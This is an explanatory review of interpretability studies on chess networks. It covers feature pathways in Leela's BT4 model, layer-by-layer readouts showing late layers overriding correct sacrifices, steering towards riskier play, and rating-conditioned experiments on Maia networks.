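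A simpler explanation is that Leela's training rewards winning, not winning quickly, so if fxg7+ and Qxd7 also win, training would do little to make the network prefer the mate. Without the g2 pawn, White's king may be in danger, and the slower moves may no longer win. Evaluating all three moves with an engine, with and without the pawn, would help settle this. The pathway also doesn't show whether an earlier layer already favoured the mate and later layers reversed that.

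### Other positions

Lin and colleagues describe four more pathways. One is for a knight sacrifice on g6 followed by a rook mate on h4, the pattern that Jenner and colleagues used to illustrate look-ahead. In BT4, a group of rook-attack features is active on h4 before the rook gets there, and a Lorsa feature in the last layer carries information from h4 to g6. This agrees with the earlier patching results in a different version of Leela and adds named features along the pathway.

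The pathway also includes a feature for the black pawn on h7 covering g6. This feature is relevant to Black's reply, the capture on g6, which earlier experiments had barely detected. But the pawn already covers g6 on the current board, so the feature doesn't show that the network represents the capture as a future move.

The hardest case is a sacrifice, Ne5, which Lin and colleagues say is the only move that keeps White's advantage. BT4 gives it 42.7%. The pathway has features that suggest opening a file for a rook and a later queen move to f7, but none that represents the coordination of the knights on c3, which is also part of the idea. For these four positions, Lin and colleagues describe the features but report no edits like those in the Qxh7+ example. Someone who knows why a move is good can easily find features that seem to fit, so the descriptions are best read as hypotheses.

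### Mostly separate features for competing moves

To see whether BT4 uses the same features for different moves, Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two most likely moves. They measured the overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. With sets of this size, an overlap of 7% means about 13 features are shared.

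| Positions | Mean overlap | Shared features, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | about 13 |
| Top move at least 80 points ahead | 1.63% | about 3 |
| Top two moves within 20 points | 8.39% | about 15 |
| Both moves start on the same square | 13.7% | about 24 |
| Features chosen at random | 0.17% | fewer than 1 |

The two moves clearly depend on mostly different features, but some of this difference follows from the architecture. BT4 scores a move from the activations on its starting and target squares, so moves between different squares should depend on different parts of the board. The 1.63% is also hard to interpret because when the top move leads by 80 percentage points, the second has a probability of at most 10%. Lin and colleagues avoid building pathways for moves below 25% because the results are noisier.

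Features also affect later features in their own pathway much more than those in the competing one. In positions with a clear favourite, removing an earlier feature changed later ones in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, compared with 1.8% in the competing pathway. These percentages are relative to each feature's original value, so barely active features can have a large influence on the average.

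Another measure tracks where on the board the decision takes shape. For each layer, Lin and colleagues added up the effects of the features on each square and calculated

share = (W_start + W_end) / Σₚ Wₚ

where Wₚ is the total for square p, and "start" and "end" are the squares the chosen move leaves and reaches. Over 1,000 random positions, the share rose through the network and came close to 1 in the last layer.

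The important information almost has to be on the move's target square by the end, because after the last attention step, information on other squares can no longer affect the move's own score. The gradual rise in the target square's importance before that is more informative, and it matches the patching results for the knight puzzle, where the important information also reached the target square only in the late layers.

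### How much of BT4 this explains

A pathway with 200 features keeps about one in 290 of the features active in the position. The features also miss part of what each layer computes. For every stand-in, the average size of the error is less than 30% of the average size of the output it approximates, and the explained variance is above 0.6, so at worst nearly 40% of the variation in a layer's output is missing. The Lorsa features explain less of this variation in the middle layers, which researchers understand least.

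Lin and colleagues don't report how well BT4 plays with its layers replaced, and this can't be inferred from the reconstruction scores. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model and left its attention intact. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%, but the new model's top prediction matched the original's only 50% of the time on a set of prompts that excluded the easiest. Small errors in one layer can grow in the next. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better predictions. An MLP's most active neurons, with a small learned correction, reproduced its output less accurately than transcoders did but preserved the model's predictions better.

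Zhang ran the test on a small Othello network. With his dictionaries, the network predicted legal moves with 99.3–99.6% accuracy, compared with 99.62% for the original. However, he trained the dictionaries specifically to preserve those predictions, and finding legal moves on a 6 × 6 board is much easier than choosing good chess moves. The obvious test for BT4 is to replace all 30 parts at once and run the resulting network on the same mate puzzles.

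Researchers also have established ways to score a single graph. Ameisen and colleagues add an "error node" wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activation. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines the replacement score as the share of influence from input to output that passes only through features, not error nodes. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, this score was 0.61 for transcoders that write to several layers and 0.37 for separate transcoders in each layer, the kind that Lin and colleagues use. BT4's pathways have no error nodes and no such score, so nobody knows how much of the decision about Qxh7+ passes outside the features.

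Naming the features is slow because people have to do it. Language models still label them unreliably, even when given the board and the squares where a feature is active. Some features make no sense to people either, and Lin and colleagues don't report what share can be interpreted. They also find many features easier to interpret within a pathway than alone. That helps, but it makes it more tempting to choose a label that fits the proposed explanation of the pathway.

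The study covers only one chess network, but the method has also been applied to a language model. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which includes several of Lin and colleagues, used the same two kinds of stand-in on Qwen3-1.7B. That version also lists the pairs of features that make one position attend to another. A similar list for BT4 could show why the bishop features on h7 attend to d3, a step that the current pathways don't separate from the rest.

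BT4's other mistakes would be a good test of this account. It failed about 80 of the 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles in Lin and colleagues' sample. If features that make White or Black look safe are a common cause, researchers should be able to identify them in the pathway for each position and predict which one to remove so that BT4 chooses the mating move. Removing the predicted features should succeed more often than removing equally influential features chosen at random.

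## How the late layers turn middle-layer findings into a move

The pathway study could not show whether an earlier layer of BT4 had favoured the mate in one that the network missed. Sandmann and colleagues looked for such reversals in thousands of positions. They compared the move each layer would play with the network's final move, using T82, the version of Leela from the original look-ahead experiments.

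### Reading a move from every layer

Many language models normalise a copy of the residual stream before each attention step and each MLP, and leave the stream itself alone. If **h**ₗ is the stream after step l and F is what that step computes, then

**h**ₗ = **h**ₗ₋₁ + F(norm(**h**ₗ₋₁))

The final residual stream is a middle layer's stream plus everything later steps add. The ordinary logit lens leaves out those additions, normalises the middle layer's stream once and applies the output head to the result.

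Leela normalises the stream itself after every addition:

**h**ₗ = norm(α**h**ₗ₋₁ + F(**h**ₗ₋₁))

Here α is a constant of about 2.34. The normalisation subtracts the average of a square's 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each number by its own learned scale and adds a learned constant. The layers run from 0 to 14 and each normalises twice, so the stream after layer 10 goes through eight more normalisations before it reaches the output head. If one of the 768 numbers has a learned scale of 1.1 in all eight and another has a scale of 1, the first roughly doubles relative to the second. A lens that skipped these steps would give the output head numbers in the wrong proportions.

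Sandmann and colleagues therefore run the remaining layers with F set to zero. They keep the learned scales, recompute the averages and standard deviations, and leave out the learned constants, which they count as part of what later layers add. Leaving out the constants is debatable, but keeping them changed the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. They also decided against the common alternative of training a separate decoder for each layer to imitate the final output. Such a decoder would tend to hide the disagreements they wanted to find.

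### Playing strength by layer

Sandmann and colleagues turned every layer into a player and held a tournament to see how good each layer's preferences are. Each pair played 400 games from 200 openings, and each player always chose its highest-probability move.

| Layer read | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 11 | 1,117 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
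| 14 (the network's output) | 2,268 |

The rating climbs quickly up to layer 5, gains only 89 points over the next five layers and then rises steeply. The last layer adds 598 points, which by the usual Elo formula corresponds to scoring about 97% against the layer before it. Until about layer 12, a layer's ranking of the moves has very little in common with the final ranking, although most layers are about as decisive as the output. So the late layers mostly reorder the moves instead of gradually sharpening an existing ranking.

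The middle layers may be doing useful work even where the ratings stay flat. The output head learned to read only what layer 14 produces, and a middle layer may hold useful information in a form that the output head can't read. The information may also be on the wrong square. At layer 10, Leela already depends on information at the third move's target square, which the output head usually doesn't read when it scores the first move. In layer 12, where the ratings start to climb steeply, attention head L12H12 moves such information to a square that the output head does read. This is consistent with L12H12 contributing to the climb, though one attention head is unlikely to account for a gain of 239 points.

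### Forgotten puzzles

Leela's output solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. In some of the puzzles it fails, an earlier layer has the solution but the output does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles" and found the same pattern in four other Leela networks.

To collect more examples, they applied the filters from the look-ahead experiments to about 900,000 puzzles. They kept a puzzle if the correct first move was the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the output. Leela also had to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the preceding ones were on the board, so it could clearly find the rest of the combination. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles that passed the same filters.

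In one example, Black wins by capturing on g4 with a rook, which gives check and sacrifices the rook.

| Black's move | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Layer 13 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rook takes g4 (winning) | 71.7% | 88.0% | 61.0% | 12.1% |
| Rook to f1 (about level) | 0.5% | 2.0% | 16.9% | 40.4% |
| Rook to h1 (about level) | 0.4% | 0.9% | 5.0% | 23.0% |

Leela's value head gives Black a 97.9% chance of winning after the capture and 0.8% after the rook move to f1. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rates the position after the solution above the position after the move Leela chose. But in the starting positions of forgotten puzzles, before any move is played, it gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% for solved ones. The value head learned to forecast the results of Leela's own play, so a low figure makes sense where Leela usually goes wrong. Neither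 output head, then, shows that the network has found the win.

The rook example also shows why a correct move at a middle layer doesn't prove that the network has solved the puzzle. Layer 4 already favoured the capture, and the early layers tend to favour captures whether or not they work. A crude preference like this will sometimes match the right move by luck at the input or one of the 14 layers. In other puzzles, the right move leads at an earlier layer and only narrowly loses in the output. In one mate in two, the correct queen sacrifice fell from 57.0% at layer 13 to 35.99% in the output, just behind a pawn move at 36.12%.

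### Whether look-ahead still works

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, ablation and probing experiments on forgotten puzzles and found much the same patterns as on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. If the solutions came only from luck, forgotten puzzles should have shown little sign of look-ahead.

- Patching the third move's target square had an unusually large effect in 85.9% of the puzzles where they could run the test. They counted an effect as unusually large if it exceeded 95% of the effects from patching random squares.
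- Removing the one attention weight in L12H12 that links the third move to the first did more damage than removing the head's other 4,095 weights in 61.6% of puzzles.
- Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Probes on a copy of Leela with random weights also did worse on forgotten puzzles, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with what Leela learned. (The probes had to start from the correct first move's square, because Leela hadn't chosen that move.)

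Information about the winning line is present and affects the probability of the correct move, but this doesn't show that the middle-layer solution depends on it. To test that, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles that showed signs of look-ahead and had the solution ranked first at layer 13. They cut the link in L12H12 and read layer 13 again. The solution lost first place in 29.9% of cases, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other weights. Cutting a similar link in head L13H3 as well raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a matching control.

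These figures are minimums, since the information can reach the first move's square by other routes. Still, in more than half of these puzzles nobody has shown that look-ahead produced the solution. The study's conclusion that look-ahead operates normally in forgotten puzzles seems right for the signals it measured, but too strong if it means that look-ahead produced every forgotten solution.

The network usually loses the solution very late. The solution ranked first in 3,781 of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles (44%) after layer 13, and in 63.4% after layer 14's attention step. Only the last MLP remains after that step, so it removes the solution from first place in nearly two thirds of forgotten puzzles. This MLP changes many decisions, mostly for the better, but it also spoils some good ones. Its output is far larger than that of any earlier MLP, and it belongs to the layer that adds almost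 600 rating points.

### Safe play as an explanation

In the general puzzle set, 57% of forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of solved ones. Among the 8,648 filtered puzzles the share is 87.3%, but the filters select for sacrifices, so the first comparison is more informative. Of the 8,648 solutions, 76.9% are checks and 77.9% are captures, but Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3% of the puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues suspect that Leela has learned a preference for safe play, which helps in most positions but leads it to the wrong move in these.

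To measure such preferences, they borrowed scores for king safety and threats from Stockfish 8, as the AlphaZero concept probes had. If c(s) is a concept's score in position s, s′ₘ is the position after move m, and πₗ(m) is the probability that layer l gives the move, the layer's preference for the concept is

Δcₗ = Σₘ πₗ(m) [c(s′ₘ) − c(s)]

A layer's preference is the average change in a score, such as king safety, if one picks moves at random with the layer's probabilities. Suppose a position has only two moves, a quiet one that raises the player's king safety by 20 and a sacrifice that lowers it by 40. A layer that gives the quiet move 30% and the sacrifice 70% has a preference of 0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 40 = −22. A later layer that gives the quiet move 80% and the sacrifice 20% has a preference of 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40 = 8.

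Across 10,000 positions from computer chess games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. The late layers put more weight on the player's own king safety and on reducing the opponent's threats. This fits the explanation, but one would expect some shift like this anyway, because the late layers' moves are much stronger and better players leave fewer pieces open to capture.

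The steering experiment is a stronger test. Sandmann and colleagues calculated how a small change to the activations at a given layer would alter the output's preference for a concept, and averaged this over ordinary positions to get a direction **g**. They then added a multiple of it:

**h**′ = **h** + α n **g** / ‖**g**‖

where n is the average length of the layer's activations. The best setting was α = −0.5 at layer 13, for the concept of reducing the opponent's threats. That is a big push, half as long as a typical activation. It raised the share of general puzzles solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. On the separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles, it recovered 71.7%, or about 6,200. Random directions helped far less, and for all four safety-related concepts the direction that helped was the one towards riskier play.

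This is good evidence that Leela would solve many more puzzles if it gave less weight to the opponent's threats, but weaker evidence that this weighting caused the forgotten solutions. Puzzles reward aggression by design, as Sandmann and colleagues point out, so a push towards aggression could help regardless of what caused the original mistake. The same push also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, where there was no earlier solution to override. The published percentages imply about 450 forgotten puzzles in the general set and 690 that no layer solved, so about 45% of the new solutions were to puzzles that no layer had solved.

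The late layers also keep most sacrifices. The same percentages imply that Leela forgot roughly 260 general puzzles with a sacrifice and solved about 2,300. If a preference for safety is involved, some other factor must determine when it overrides a sacrifice.

Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how the network implements the preference, and that Stockfish's scores may not match whatever Leela represents. So a bias towards safe play probably contributes to the forgetting, but no one has yet explained the override in the last MLP in terms of its weights. Finding an explanation looks feasible because that MLP has only 1,024 neurons per square. Researchers could check which of them lower the score of a correct sacrifice and whether those neurons respond to the opponent's threats.

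### What training would have asked for

Leela learns to imitate a search. That search might not favour these solutions if other moves also win, as may have happened with BT4's missed mate. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search used in Leela's training on every forgotten puzzle. The solution received 93.1% of the visits on average and was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. In 77.5% of puzzles, layer 13 was closer to the search results than the final output was, as measured by the training loss.

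On the forgotten puzzles, Leela gave other winning moves only 0.7% of its probability on average and clearly losing moves 27.0%, so these are real mistakes even by the standard it was trained on. Sandmann and colleagues think these positions probably never came up in training, so nothing corrected the network there.

Leela's search recovers forgotten puzzles if it has enough time. The search gives each move an exploration bonus proportional to the probability the policy gives it, so a solution with a probability of 5% starts with a tenth of the bonus it would have at 50%. The engine needed less search to solve forgotten puzzles, and more to solve the others, when it used layer 13's probabilities instead of the output's.

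### Networks that imitate weaker players

In Leela, researchers have to infer a conflict between what the network computes and what it plays. A similar conflict is easier to study in the Maia networks because the player's rating is one of their inputs. An experimenter can keep the board and the weights fixed and change only the rating.

Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this to test whether stronger play draws on deeper layers. He studied a version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters and 8 layers of 16 attention heads. He removed each head in turn, measured how much the score of a chosen move changed, and calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

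depth = Σₗ l Mₗ / Σₗ Mₗ

where Mₗ is the total change from removing the heads of layer l one at a time. His main examples were forks that attack the king and queen at once. As the rating input rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased at every step, by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 for pawn, bishop and rook forks.

The average depth can increase even if the shallow heads contribute no less. If layer 2 contributes 6 and layer 6 contributes 2, the average depth is 3, and if layer 6's contribution grows to 6, the average becomes 4. Something like this happens with knight forks. As the rating rises, the effect of one head in layer 2 stays roughly constant, while the effects of two heads in layers 5 and 7 grow four- to eightfold and reach 30% of the total.

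Litman's other results don't support his comparison of this shift with human players, who plan further ahead as they improve. A layer of the network doesn't correspond to a move of planning, and the shift was no larger for mates in three than for mates in one. Even blunders shifted deeper, by 0.2 to 0.3 layers, although the network became less likely to play them. A higher rating seems to bring in later attention heads generally, with an extra shift for certain patterns. The measure leaves out the MLPs and can miss redundant heads, and Litman doesn't show that the deeper heads cause the better moves. His results come mainly from one small network, though early tests on a smaller and a larger version suggested the same.

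Jiao and colleagues ran their steering experiment on positions where Maia-2 blunders at a lower rating but plays the best move at a higher one. They also tested whether the network has the information for the better move at low ratings. They trained probes for 172 concepts, such as whether a piece on a given square has more attackers than defenders. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy hardly changed with the rating. Probes trained at the highest rating were still about 93% accurate at the lowest.

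This stability is less surprising given that all 172 concepts are facts about the current board, and that the rating enters Maia-2 only in its two attention blocks, after a convolutional network has processed the board. The probes don't test whether Maia-2 represents the consequences of a move equally well at every rating.

In a second experiment, Jiao and colleagues froze everything except the last linear layer, which turns the final activations into move scores, and retrained that layer to give the best move. They trained a separate version for each of 71 concepts.

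| Player's rating | Best move, original layer | Best move, retrained layer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 91.2% |

Retrained only on activations from the highest rating, the layer still produced the best move in 80.0% of cases for players rated below 1200. The low-rating activations must therefore contain most of what a linear layer needs to pick the better move. The same team recovered only 42.7% by strengthening dictionary units.

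Maia-2's activations contain information useful for choosing the best move, but part of the choice may come from the retraining. The results therefore don't show that Maia-2 identifies the best move and then plays a worse one. Each layer was retrained only on positions where the best move dealt with one particular concept, such as a threat to the piece on e4, so it could learn to move or defend that piece whenever possible. On positions that involved other concepts, the retrained layers mostly did worse than the original. Jiao and colleagues also note that success at the last layer doesn't mean that Maia-2 adapts to the rating there. The original last layer is the same for every rating, so the difference in play must arise earlier.

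### Predicting moves from a known algorithm

The same look-ahead signals appear in the 23,601 puzzles Leela solved and the 8,648 forgotten ones. Someone with a complete account of only the look-ahead would therefore probably expect Leela to solve them all, and would be wrong about 27% of the time. A wrong move also doesn't show that the network failed to compute the right one. In Maia-2, a weak move can come from activations that would support a strong one.

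An account that predicts the output has to include how the late layers weigh the result of look-ahead against everything else that affects a move's score. For Leela, a direct test would be to predict, among new puzzles where the solution ranks first just before the last MLP, which ones will have another move ranked first in the output. The prediction should beat a simple rule based on how far ahead the solution is at that point. In the forgotten puzzles where Sandmann and colleagues cut the link in L12H12, the solution's median probability at layer 13 was only 39%, so many of these leads were small and a modest change of any kind could have reversed them.
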